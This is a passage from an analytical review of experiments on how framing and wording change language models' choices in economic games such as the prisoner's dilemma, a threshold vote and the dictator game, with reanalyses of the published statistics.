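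The case for LLaMa-2 rests partly on its mixing C and D in the two games where a rational player could defend either. Lorè and Heydari suggest that it may have recognised this. The mixing could also reflect uncertainty, since a model at a temperature of 0.8 will give both answers whenever neither is much more likely than the other. Lorè and Heydari also acknowledge that LLaMa-2 sometimes chose the dominated action in the prisoner's dilemma and in Prisoner's Delight, which weakens the case further.

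### Ranking the influences

To compare the influence of games and settings, Lorè and Heydari used dominance analysis. This method starts from a regression, an equation that predicts each choice from a set of variables. Here there were nine yes-or-no variables, one for each game and one for each setting. A statistic called R² measures how well the regression fits, where 0 means that the variables don't help at all and 1 means that they predict perfectly. (For choices between two options, statisticians use a close analogue of the usual R².)

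A variable's contribution is the increase in R² when the analyst adds it. That increase depends on which other variables are already in the regression, so dominance analysis tries every possible set of them. For n variables, the score of variable v is

C(v) = (1/n) × Σₖ average of [R²(S and v) − R²(S)],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and the average is over all sets S of k other variables. Suppose, for example, that there were only two variables, that the game alone gave an R² of 0.50, that the setting alone gave 0.20, and that both together gave 0.60. The game adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so it scores 0.45. The setting adds 0.20 or 0.10, so it scores 0.15. With nine variables, the analyst has to fit 511 regressions.

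For GPT-3.5, the friends setting ranked first, and all five settings ranked above all four games. For GPT-4, a game ranked first and the friends setting second, followed by the other games. For LLaMa-2, the friends setting ranked first, followed by a mix of games and settings. Lorè and Heydari then averaged the scores of the four games and of the five settings. They concluded that settings affected GPT-3.5 more than games did, while games had more effect on the other two models, particularly GPT-4.

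The scores also add up to the R² of the full regression, as in the example, where 0.45 and 0.15 make 0.60. The scores in the 2023 version give these totals.

| Model | Four games | Five settings | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.246 | 0.877 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.457 |

Using totals instead of averages changes the conclusions about two of the models. For LLaMa-2, games no longer have a larger effect than settings. They did in the averages only because Lorè and Heydari divided the games' total by four and the settings' total by five. GPT-3.5 does respond more to settings than to games, but neither predicts much of its behavior. Lorè and Heydari describe it as highly sensitive to context, which is true only relative to its very weak response to payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the friends setting moved GPT-3.5 by 24 points and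 GPT-4 by 99.

Dominance scores also depend on which games and settings the experimenters included. GPT-4's choices would have seemed to depend almost entirely on the setting if they had tested only the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift, and almost entirely on the game if they had left out the friends setting. Because the regressions had no separate terms for combinations of game and setting, a single score can't show that the friends setting mattered a great deal in one game and not at all in another.

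### What else changed in the friends prompt

Lorè and Heydari printed their prompts in full, and the friends prompt differs from the business prompt in more than the relationship and the model's own goal. In the business prompt, the other executive also wants to maximise profits or benefits. In the friends prompt, the other friend wants to preserve the friendship and follow rules that suit their beliefs, which is a good reason to expect cooperation. The business prompt ends by asking for the best outcome for the firm, and the friends prompt for "the most harmonious outcome for your friendship". The wording could thus have affected the model's choices through its beliefs about the other player, through its preferences, or simply as an instruction.

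The user prompt was the same in every setting and asked the model to aim for the highest possible score. This agreed with the system prompt for executives, but a model playing a friend had to reconcile it with an instruction to do what was best for the friendship. Lorè and Heydari wrote in a 2024 summary of their work that the setting prompts were also meant to make the model act like a game-theoretic agent that maximises its own benefits. The business, diplomacy and team prompts do this, but the friends prompt doesn't.

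When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain why it cooperated with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, the first reason it gave was that "our ultimate goal is to benefit the friendship and align with shared values". This closely follows the wording of the system prompt. GPT-4 also wrote that because the friends would decide only once, there would be no later chance to make up for a betrayal. A textbook player would treat the single round as a reason to defect, since nobody can retaliate afterward.

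The explanation is weak evidence about what caused the choices. It comes from a separate run in which GPT-4 was free to write at length, and Lorè and Heydari warn against assuming that a model's stated reasons match its inner workings. But the explanation fits the system prompt, and a model that cooperated for this reason was following its instructions.

The environment setting partly tests how much the goal matters. Its players are business leaders, not friends, but their goal includes the company's public image as well as its interests. GPT-4 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma in this setting than in the business, diplomacy or team settings, and for LLaMa-2 it was the second most cooperative setting overall. For these two models, cooperation was highest where the goal went furthest beyond private gain. GPT-3.5 didn't follow this order, since it cooperated more as a diplomat than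 as a business leader choosing an environmental policy. The word "environmental" may also have encouraged cooperation by itself.

GPT-4's 99-point jump therefore can't be attributed to the relationship alone. The jump still matters to anyone using such a model as an agent, because a real counterpart could change several of these things at once. Lorè and Heydari point out that an adversary may choose a framing deliberately, and that a model might not recognise this as a strategic move.

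### Arithmetic errors and the wrong game

The explanations that Lorè and Heydari collected also contain plain mistakes. GPT-3.5, playing Prisoner's Delight as an executive, listed all the payoffs correctly but then recommended D on the grounds that 2 points is more than 3. In Snowdrift, it called 5 points each the highest potential outcome shortly after listing 10 as a possible payoff for D. It chose C, which someone who saw only the choice might have mistaken for generosity.

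LLaMa-2 reasoned in a more formal style but made similar errors. As an executive in Prisoner's Delight, it said that C would earn 3 points against a cooperator, when the payoff in the prompt was 10. It then correctly looked for the action that was best in both cases, but it used the wrong numbers and chose D. As a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, it described 5 points as the highest possible score and chose C.

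GPT-4 had a different weakness in that it tended to take every game for a prisoner's dilemma. Lorè and Heydari suggest this may be because that game is so common in its training text. GPT-4 called the executives' Stag Hunt a classic prisoner's dilemma, for example. It still chose C, because both firms would earn the maximum of 10 points and the other executive could be expected to see that too. So GPT-4 could misname a game and still respond to its payoffs.

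These errors could also explain GPT-3.5's defections in Prisoner's Delight, which Lorè and Heydari suggest might reflect spite, meaning a preference for the other player to lose. A model that treats 2 as more than 3 could defect there without any such preference. A low response to payoffs can mean that a model gives points little weight or that it can't compare them, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

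### Thousands of generated stories

Five fixed settings are also a small sample of the situations an agent might face. Robinson and Burden (2025) made this objection in *Framing the Game*, and also objected that a list of payoffs signals to the model that it is playing a game. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write the stories instead. Each story combined one of ten topics, such as business, sport or fifth-century politics, with a real or imaginary world and with players who were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. They generated 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations.

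Robinson and Burden gave the story writer the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), with instructions to describe the outcomes without stating the numbers. They then gave each story twice to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, swapping the labels A and B the second time. They told the models to ignore any consequences beyond the story.

The relationship between the players also affected cooperation here, though far less than it did for GPT-4. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral acquaintances 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. The story's topic had a larger effect on some models. Llama, for example, cooperated in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century global politics and 26% of stories about sport.

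Some effects appeared only when features of the story were combined. Moving the stories from the real world to an imaginary one made almost no difference on average, but in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cut GPT-4o's cooperation from 98% to 37%. A study that used only a handful of fixed settings could easily miss a swing like this, or mistake it for a typical result.

A simple statistical model given only the topic, world, relationship and order of the options correctly predicted 70% to 74% of the choices. Always guessing each language model's more common choice would have been right about 52% to 59% of the time. Some of the remaining variation was arbitrary. Swapping the letters A and B changed the decision 15% of the time for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o, usually towards less cooperation when the cooperative option came second. Lorè and Heydari always put C first,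 so their rates may include some of this bias.

Removing the numbers made the stories more realistic, but it also meant that they didn't necessarily preserve the games' payoffs. In Robinson and Burden's example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loans. If both choose strict loans, they have moderate success in promoting economic stability. If only one switches to flexible loans, it gains reputation or influence in the short term. A director who cared about economic stability could reasonably prefer the first outcome, and for that director the story isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Differences in the models' choices between stories may therefore come from the payoffs they inferred as well as from the framing. However, their choices varied just as much when they explicitly identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma.

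### Newer models

Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which are now of historical interest. There appears to be no direct rerun of their experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The 2026 analysis by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reuses the original results. Several newer experiments are similar in some respects.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has the design most similar to Lorè and Heydari's. It covers the same four types of game in neutral, business, environmental, social, team and international settings, and names the actions A and B. But the payoffs are different and the same two agents play ten rounds, so an agent may cooperate to avoid retaliation. Lorè and Heydari ruled this out by using a single round.

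*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) tests two versions of GPT-5.6 on a single choice with a fixed table of payoffs. Two hospital managers each decide whether to send emergency supplies to the other. In one version of the story, a shared arrangement covers supplies at both hospitals, and in the other, each hospital has its own arrangement. This isolates a change of setting well, but with only one game it can't show whether the models would respond to different payoffs. Each combination of conditions has only ten runs, so a single cooperation rate could be off by about 30 percentage points.

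*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project and concluded that the story didn't significantly alter the models' core behaviour. With the story, Llama 3.3 70B's contributions rose from 93.5% to 94.0% of the maximum, but they had little room to rise. For o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, the share of free riders (players who leave the contributing to others) fell substantially, from 69.3% to 45.7%, though o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama.

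*GT-HarmBench* provides the broadest results for newer models. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. In 28 stories where the players' interests didn't conflict, every model reached the best joint outcome at least 96% of the time. Newer models therefore no longer seem to fail as GPT-3.5 did in Prisoner's Delight, the closest equivalent in the older experiment. But cooperation rates differed widely in stories of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of them, GPT-5.2 in 59% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

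Adding numerical payoffs to these stories and to stories of Chicken also affected the models differently. The rate of the best joint outcome fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Because models from the same period differ this much, GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% is a poor guide to how any particular newer model would behave.

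## Competition, joint enemies and a threshold vote

In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, the other player existed only in the prompt, and the models were never told what it had chosen. In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) instead had two copies of the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, play each other. They played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with T = 28, R = 20, P = 8 and S = 0, in cents. Both copies were told how many rounds there would be. In each round, one copy moved first, and the other was given that move before choosing its own.

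The first mover therefore has to guess how the second mover will reply. Suppose the second mover always defects if the first mover defects, and cooperates with probability r if the first mover cooperates. In a single round, the first mover earns an average of 20r cents by cooperating and 8 cents by defecting, so cooperating is better if r is above 0.4. The second mover already knows the first mover's choice, and earns 8 cents more by defecting either way. Selfish players would therefore both defect in the last round. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they would defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round.

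Engel and colleagues described this game in three ways. In the baseline, each copy was "together with another participant". In the enemy frame, the two had a joint enemy. They deterred it if both cooperated, and it prevailed if both defected. In the competition frame, they were rivals in a market. If both cooperated, they would "successfully exploit customers" and share the monopoly profit, while a lone defector would undercut the other's price and win all the customers. The researchers ran 200 pairs for each combination of model and frame, and the models could answer only with the name of an option.

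The payoffs, the frames and the last column of this table of cooperation rates come from an earlier experiment on people, *What does "clean" really mean?* (Engel and Rand, 2014).

| Frame | Pairs of GPT-3.5 | Pairs of GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The competition frame lowered cooperation by 17 points among people, 20 among copies of GPT-3.5 and 58 among copies of the newer GPT-4. Engel and colleagues had expected the two models to respond alike because they assumed that both had learned from the same data. The enemy frame also lowered cooperation in both models, but had no significant effect on people.

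### How much stronger was the effect in GPT-4?

The figures for models are averages over ten rounds. Engel and Rand's participants, recruited online, played only one round and chose at the same time as their partners, so the fairest comparison is with the models' first round. Engel and colleagues don't list exact rates by round, but they tested which multiples of 10% the data ruled out, which gives a range for each rate.

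| Frame | GPT-3.5, round 1 | GPT-3.5, round 10 | GPT-4, round 1 | GPT-4, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80–90% | above 90% | above 90% | above 90% |
| Joint enemy | 60–80% | above 80% | 80–90% | 60–80% |
| Competition | 50–70% | 80–90% | 50–70% | 30–40% |

Under the competition frame, both models cooperated 50–70% of the time in round one. Most of the difference between them appeared later, as GPT-3.5 became more cooperative and GPT-4 became less so. The enemy frame doesn't seem to have affected GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 in round one either.

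The competition frame lowered GPT-4's first-round cooperation by at least 20 points, and perhaps by as much as 50, compared with the baseline. That is probably still a larger drop than the 17 points in people, but the 58-point average exaggerates the difference. Even the first round isn't exactly comparable with the human result, because half of the choices were replies to a move the model had already seen, and both players had nine more rounds to play.

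The researchers' regressions don't support retaliation as the cause of GPT-4's later decline in cooperation, at least for first movers. Under the competition frame, a machine partner's defection raised the first mover's chance of cooperating in the next round by about 2 points. The researchers report no similar estimate for second movers, who may have retaliated more.

Engel and Rand also tried a second set of payoffs, with T = 36, R = 20, P = 16 and S = 0, so that defecting gained 16 cents instead of 8. The competition frame lowered cooperation under both sets. The enemy frame (which they called "Protection") lowered it only when defecting gained more. This suggests that a frame's effect can depend on the payoffs, although the difference between the two sets was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Engel and colleagues gave the models only the payoffs with the smaller gain, so their results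 can't show whether the frame's effect on models also depends on the payoffs.

### What cooperation means in the story

The payoff table is the same in all three frames, but cooperation doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In the competition frame, two firms that cooperate are fixing prices at their customers' expense. The customers aren't players and their losses aren't in the payoffs, but a player could still defect out of concern for them.

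Another, smaller difference was that the baseline and enemy prompts ended by asking how many cents the model would give its partner, while the competition prompt asked only which option it would choose. A question about giving may itself encourage cooperation.

Engel and colleagues tested seven other frames, and two of them help separate the effect of a hostile setting from the effect of harming outsiders. In the procurement frame, two firms bid for a government contract, and cooperating means keeping the price high. In the war frame, two countries have armies, and cooperating means not attacking. The published regressions imply that copies of GPT-4 cooperated about 37% of the time in the procurement frame and 99% in the war frame, so a hostile setting didn't by itself make GPT-4 less cooperative. Of these frames, it cooperated least in the two where cooperation meant collusion against someone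 outside the game.

GPT-3.5 fits this pattern less closely. The same calculation gives about 44% cooperation in the procurement frame and 55% in the war frame, so it may have responded to the theme of conflict as well as to the collusion.

The average rates fit two explanations for GPT-4's defection. The frame may have changed its preferences, so that it defected to avoid exploiting customers. Or it may have predicted that its partner would refuse to collude, and defected to avoid earning nothing.

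The last round could help to distinguish them, because the second mover in round ten already knows what the first mover did and nobody can retaliate afterwards. In the baseline, both models still cooperated more than 90% of the time in that round. Each role accounts for half of the choices, so at least 80% of second movers must have cooperated, and their cooperation can't have been purely strategic.

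Under the competition frame, GPT-4's rate in the last round was 30–40%, but this figure also combines the two roles. Separate rates would show whether second movers still reciprocated cooperation as reliably as in the baseline. If they did, the belief route would be the better explanation, as it was for the Swedish students who moved in turn.

### When the partner is human

In August 2023, Engel and colleagues had GPT-4 play the same ten rounds with students in Cologne. GPT-4 always moved first, and each side knew whether its partner was a person or an AI. There were 96 pairs in the baseline, 106 in the enemy frame and 102 in the competition frame. Only the students earned real money, though it is unclear whether payment could motivate a model.

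The researchers show these results as charts, but their regressions give the approximate averages over ten rounds.

| Frame | Pairs of GPT-4 | GPT-4 playing a person | People playing GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.5% | 52% | 52% |
| Joint enemy | 75.6% | 67% | 55% |
| Competition | 41.2% | 54% | 48% |

Cooperation in the baseline was about half what it had been between two copies of GPT-4, and cooperation varied much less across frames. The enemy frame now produced the most cooperation, because GPT-4 cooperated 16 points more in that frame than in the baseline. The students' cooperation did not differ significantly across frames.

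Engel and colleagues suggest that having people and machines play each other is itself a powerful frame, which outweighs the details of the story. They argue that people and machines may share fewer norms, so each is harder for the other to predict, and a story about markets or enemies does less to reduce that uncertainty.

This is plausible, but the partner's behavior changed along with its identity. In the baseline, 40.6% of the students defected in the first round, which copies of GPT-4 almost never did. GPT-4 reacted strongly, so the students who defected in the first round earned an average of only 102 cents over the whole game, compared with 169 for those who cooperated. (Two players who always cooperated would earn 200 each.) Once a pair has begun to retaliate, the frame has less influence on their choices, whatever the players think of humans or machines.

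The researchers' regressions suggest that GPT-4 also responded differently to defection by people and by other copies of GPT-4. A person's defection made GPT-4 far less likely to cooperate in the next round, while a copy's defection had little effect in the enemy and competition frames. (In the baseline, copies defected too rarely for a useful comparison.) This is the best evidence for the identity explanation. However, Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the difference came from GPT-4's prior beliefs about people, from people's more variable play, or from a greater sensitivity to human defection. They propose giving models move sequences recorded from earlier human players. An experimenter could then label the same sequence "human" in some runs and "artificial intelligence" in others.

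The claim that identity dominates the story is also too strong for GPT-4. The joint enemy story lowered its cooperation by 24 points when the partner was an AI and raised it by 16 when the partner was a person. If identity dominated, GPT-4 would have behaved much the same in all three stories.

Newer studies also find that a partner's identity matters. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, varied the amount of money and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Different models behaved very differently, but their behaviour was predictable from the amount and the type of opponent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that information about similarity can induce cooperation. In one version, the researchers told each agent what percentage of its partner's decision-making resembled its own, based on both agents' actual answers to a benchmark,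 and that each was still trying to maximise its own points. An agent that believes its partner reasons as it does has some reason to expect the partner to make the same choice. A description of the partner can therefore change an agent's behaviour by changing what it expects the partner to do, even if the description mentions no friendship or shared goal.

### One vote in two wordings

Engel and colleagues' competition story added customers who were not part of the payoffs. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tried to avoid such differences by describing the same rules in two ways. They gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote and ran 20 trials per wording for each model.

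In Scenario A, every living human must vote for A or B, and the prompt begins with what happens to the individual: "If you choose option A, you will survive." Anyone who chooses B will die if "less than 50% of people choose Option B". Scenario B begins with the result of the vote. If more than half choose A, "those who chose Option B will die", but if more than half choose B, "everyone will survive". In both scenarios, the model had to imagine being a living person and answer with one letter.

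The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under Scenario A and 68.8% under Scenario B.

To check whether the two wordings describe the same game, we can work out who survives under each.

| Share choosing B | Scenario A: A voters | Scenario A: B voters | Scenario B: A voters | Scenario B: B voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | live | die | live (implied) | die |
| Exactly 50% | live | live (implied) | not stated | not stated |
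| Above 50% | live | live (implied) | live | live |

Wang and Zhang treat an exact tie as a win for B in both scenarios, but Scenario B doesn't specify the result of a tie. This hardly matters in a vote of billions. Otherwise, a reader who makes ordinary assumptions about unstated details will find the same outcomes in both scenarios, so the two come very close to describing the same payoffs in different words.

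The wordings still differ in how explicit they are. Scenario A includes a statement that option A is safe, whereas in Scenario B the reader has to combine two sentences to see that nobody who chooses A can die. Only Scenario A specifies that every living human votes. If that detail mattered, it should have favoured option B in Scenario A, because the voters would include small children who might choose B without understanding the danger. The safe option was A in both wordings, so a general preference for the letter A can't explain the gap.

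### When choosing B makes sense

For a voter who cares only about surviving, A is never worse than B and sometimes better. Wang and Zhang describe A as individually rational and B as cooperative, but this is slightly misleading because nobody dies if everyone chooses A. People die only when some choose B and too few others join them.

An altruist's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. Suppose a voter values each stranger's life at v times their own. Let F be the probability that B gets less than half of the vote, which is roughly the voter's risk of dying if they choose B. Their vote helps others only if it tips the result, in which case it saves everyone else who chose B, or about half of the N voters. If f is the probability density of B's share at one half, the chance of tipping the result is about f/N. Choosing B is then worth the risk if

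(f/N) × (N/2) × v > F, or v × f > 2F.

The number of voters cancels out. A voter who considers every share for B from 0 to 100% equally likely has f = 1 and F = 1/2, and should choose B only if they value a stranger's life more than their own. If they are sure that B's share will be between 40% and 70%, with every share in that range equally likely, then f is about 3.3 and F is 1/3, so they should choose B if v is above 0.2. If they are sure that B's share will be below 40%, they should choose A however much they care about others.

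The wording could therefore change an altruist's choice for a good reason. Anyone who reads "everyone will survive" may expect other readers to find B attractive, which makes B both safer and more likely to help. The models' answers would also have been roughly self-consistent, because if all the voters had answered as the models did, B voters would have been a minority and died under Scenario A, but a majority and survived under Scenario B. Beliefs about how others will vote could thus explain the gap, but so could many other processes.

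People also tend to choose the risky option when the wording resembles Scenario B. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults, 64% of those who saw a blue and a red button chose blue, the equivalent of B. Another 19% chose red and 17% weren't sure. The other half of the sample saw yellow and purple buttons, and 62% chose the risky one, so the names of the actions made little difference. YouGov told respondents that only people who had pressed the safe button would survive if the vote fell short. Most still took the risk, so choosing B doesn't necessarily mean missing the danger. YouGov didn't test a wording like Scenario A, so there is no human framing effect to compare with the models' 64-point effect.

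### Differences between families of models

The size of the gap varies widely between families. Wang and Zhang's test statistics allow a rough comparison using φ = √(χ²/n), where χ² is the test statistic for the link between wording and choice and n is the number of trials. The value of φ ranges from 0, where knowing the wording would not help to predict the choice, to 1, where it would be enough to predict every choice.

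| Family | Models tested | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 7 | 0.85 |
| Doubao | 4 | 0.84 |
| Kimi | 3 | 0.80 |
| Claude | 14 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 15 | 0.68 |
| Grok | 3 | 0.66 |
| GPT | 18 | 0.63 |
| GLM | 8 | 0.47 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.09 |

The Mistral models chose B in every trial under Scenario B and in none under Scenario A. Their φ is just below 1 because of a small correction in the test. The share choosing B rose by 85 percentage points for Llama and by 10 for DeepSeek, the only family without a significant difference.

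The ranking may not hold for other models in the same families. In a smaller run with five trials per wording, Wang and Zhang found a 50-point gap for DeepSeek and an 18-point gap for Grok, nearly the reverse of the later result. That run covered six DeepSeek models and eight Grok models, whereas the later one covered three of each. Running each model 20 times doesn't make up for having so few models, because a model will often repeat its answer at the low temperature of 0.1. The 60 DeepSeek trials per wording are therefore closer to three observations than to 60.

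Whether a model reasoned before answering seems to matter more than its family. In trials without visible reasoning, the models chose B 5.4% of the time under Scenario A and 81.1% under Scenario B, a gap of 76 points between the wordings. With visible reasoning, the rates were 0.3% and 25.4%, a gap of 25 points. Wang and Zhang present this result as exploratory, and they don't appear to have switched reasoning on and off in the same models, so other differences between the models could be responsible. But we would expect this pattern if some models choose B under Scenario B because they haven't worked out that A is always safe. That would be a failure of comprehension, which is separate from the belief and preference routes.

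Wang and Zhang also predicted larger framing effects among isolated models than among models that could communicate. They tested only isolated models, so they did not test this prediction.

### What the models expected

Neither Engel and colleagues nor Wang and Zhang asked the models to predict what others would do, so the belief route is possible but not established in either experiment. Engel and Rand measured their human participants' beliefs after the game but left those beliefs out of their analysis.

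One obvious remedy is to ask the models what they believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such answers are meaningful. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case involved an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision that should depend on it.

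They then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with one number z between 0 and 1, its inferred degree of belief. For a choice between two actions, the formula was

logit Pr(action) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b describe how the model turns belief into action for that question. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one set of answers predicted the others well. Given two cases, the prediction put them in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of z in these models, which were also less prone to framing effects. Weaker models were much less consistent.

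In the vote, the unknown fact is whether B will reach half. An experimenter could ask separate copies of a model for that probability under each wording, offer them bets on it at different odds, and infer z from the answers. Adding the wording to the formula gives

logit Pr(B) = a + b × logit(z) + c × w,

where w is 0 for Scenario A and 1 for Scenario B. If the wording works only by the belief route, it should change z, and c should be close to 0. If z is the same under both wordings and c is large, expectations can't explain the gap. The copies that state a belief should not be the ones that vote, because a model that has just chosen B may predict a B majority to make its answer look sensible. Even then, z is an incomplete summary, since an altruist's choice also depends on how close the vote is likely to be.

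A more direct test would fix the model's expectation by telling it, under both wordings, that B is certain to get about 30% of the vote. Choosing B would then mean dying without saving anyone. If the gap disappeared, the models had probably been responding to how they expected others to vote. If many models still chose B under Scenario B, the experimenter could ask them whether a person who chooses A can ever die, to find out how many had misunderstood the rules.

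For the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter could ask copies of GPT-4 how likely the second mover is to cooperate if the first mover does, and check whether the competition frame lowers the answer to below 0.4.

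## Dividing money when the other side cannot act

In the dictator game, the receiver can't act, so a frame can't influence the dictator's choice by changing what the dictator expects the receiver to do. Researchers have now given this game to language models as well as people.

People in dictator games give away 28% of the money on average, according to a review of 129 papers cited in *Mine, Ours or Yours?* (Bergh and Wichardt, 2018). Bland changes in wording, such as the give-or-take versions that Goerg and colleagues tested, hardly affect how much people give. If language models give different amounts when the wording changes, an obvious explanation is that the wording changes their preferences, though that is not the only possible explanation.

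### A utility function for unequal shares

Economists often describe such choices with a utility function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two players, it is

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0),

where x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The weight a measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and b how much the player dislikes being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, combined 85 estimates from experiments on people and got averages of 0.43 for a and 0.29 for b. A later and larger version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), puts them at 0.47 and 0.33.

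Suppose a dictator with b = 0.29 keeps $80 out of $100 and gives away $20. The dictator is then $60 ahead, so the division is worth 80 − 0.29 × 60 = 62.6. Keeping everything is worth 71 and an equal split is worth 50, so this dictator gives nothing. If b is 0.6, keeping $80 is worth 44, keeping everything is worth 40 and an equal split is worth 50, so the equal split is best.

Each dollar the dictator gives away costs 1 and reduces the dictator's lead by 2, for a net gain of 2b − 1. The dictator should therefore keep everything if b is below 1/2 and split equally if b is above 1/2. The weight a matters only for gifts of more than half.

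No single value of b would make someone give exactly 28%, so in this model the human average has to come from a mixture of people with different values of b. Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed that 40% of people had a b of 0.6 and that everyone else had a b below 1/2. That population would give away 20% on average.

### Ten models and a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download. Each model chose what share of a pot of money to offer another player. The other player received that share if they accepted, and the model kept the whole pot if they refused. The model couldn't lose money from a refusal, so a selfish player would offer nothing.

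As a check, the researchers also ran a "pie game", in which the other player chooses which of the two shares to take. A selfish player should divide the pot equally, and the eight models in the published results did so almost exactly.

They described the dictator game in three ways. In the first, the pot "must be divided between us", so the receiver is the user. In the second, the model is told about Players A and B and plays as A. In the third, it advises Player A. Their regressions imply the following average offers when the prompt doesn't ask for a rationale.

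| Model | Advising Player A | Dividing with the user | Playing as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
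| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |

The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, but the perspective did for several models. The largest gaps are between advising and playing. These are hard to interpret because only the advice prompt reminded the model that Player A's objective was "to get the highest possible number of points", so a model that offered less when advising may have been following that instruction.

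The other two versions make a fairer comparison, since neither states a goal. Both Mistral Small models and both Phi 4 reasoning models offered less to the user than to Player B. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, offered 16% to the user and 44% to Player B. Cook and colleagues suggest that models may divide money fairly because their training rewards answers that please users. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect models to be especially generous when the user receives the money.

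The option to refuse also seems to have confused some models. Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly by saying that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 said it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both explanations would make sense in an ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal would have given the model everything. A model that misread the rules this way could still respond to a frame if the frame changed its beliefs about the receiver. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a simpler prompt that asks how much of $100 the model gives to the other player.

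### Are the models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt function to the models' offers. They counted the pot as 1 and added random noise, so that an offer p with value v(p) has the probability

Pr(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ exp(v(q)/λ),

where the sum runs over every possible offer q and λ is the amount of noise. They couldn't fit Gemma 3, because it always offered nothing. For Llama 4 Maverick, b came out at 0.17. For the other eight models, it was between 1.5 and 3.7, and the researchers concluded that these models dislike inequality more than people do.

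They use the two letters the other way round, and seem to have mixed up the human figures as a result. They compare the models' dislike of being ahead with a human figure of about 0.42, which matches people's dislike of being behind. The correct figure, 0.29, makes the gap larger.

But the size of the gap means very little. Under the published formula, the probability of each offer depends only on the two ratios (2b − 1)/λ and (1 + 2a)/λ, and two ratios can't determine three unknowns. For Phi 4, the published estimates of a = 1.82, b = 1.48 and λ = 0.31 predict the same offers as a = 0.09, b = 0.75 and λ = 0.08.

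The difference between 0.75 and 1.48 would matter in other situations. A player with b = 1.48 who had $80 when the other player had $20 would rather destroy $60 than stay ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi call this implausible, and the models had no opportunity to do it in the experiment. The offers do show whether b is above 1/2, as it is for eight of the nine models that the researchers could fit. The human average is below 1/2.

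An experimenter could measure b more precisely by changing the price of giving. If the receiver gets e dollars for every dollar given, a dictator who is ahead should give when

b > 1/(1 + e).

When each dollar given is worth only 25 cents to the receiver, the threshold for b is 0.8, so a player with b = 0.75 would stop giving and one with b = 1.48 would keep giving.

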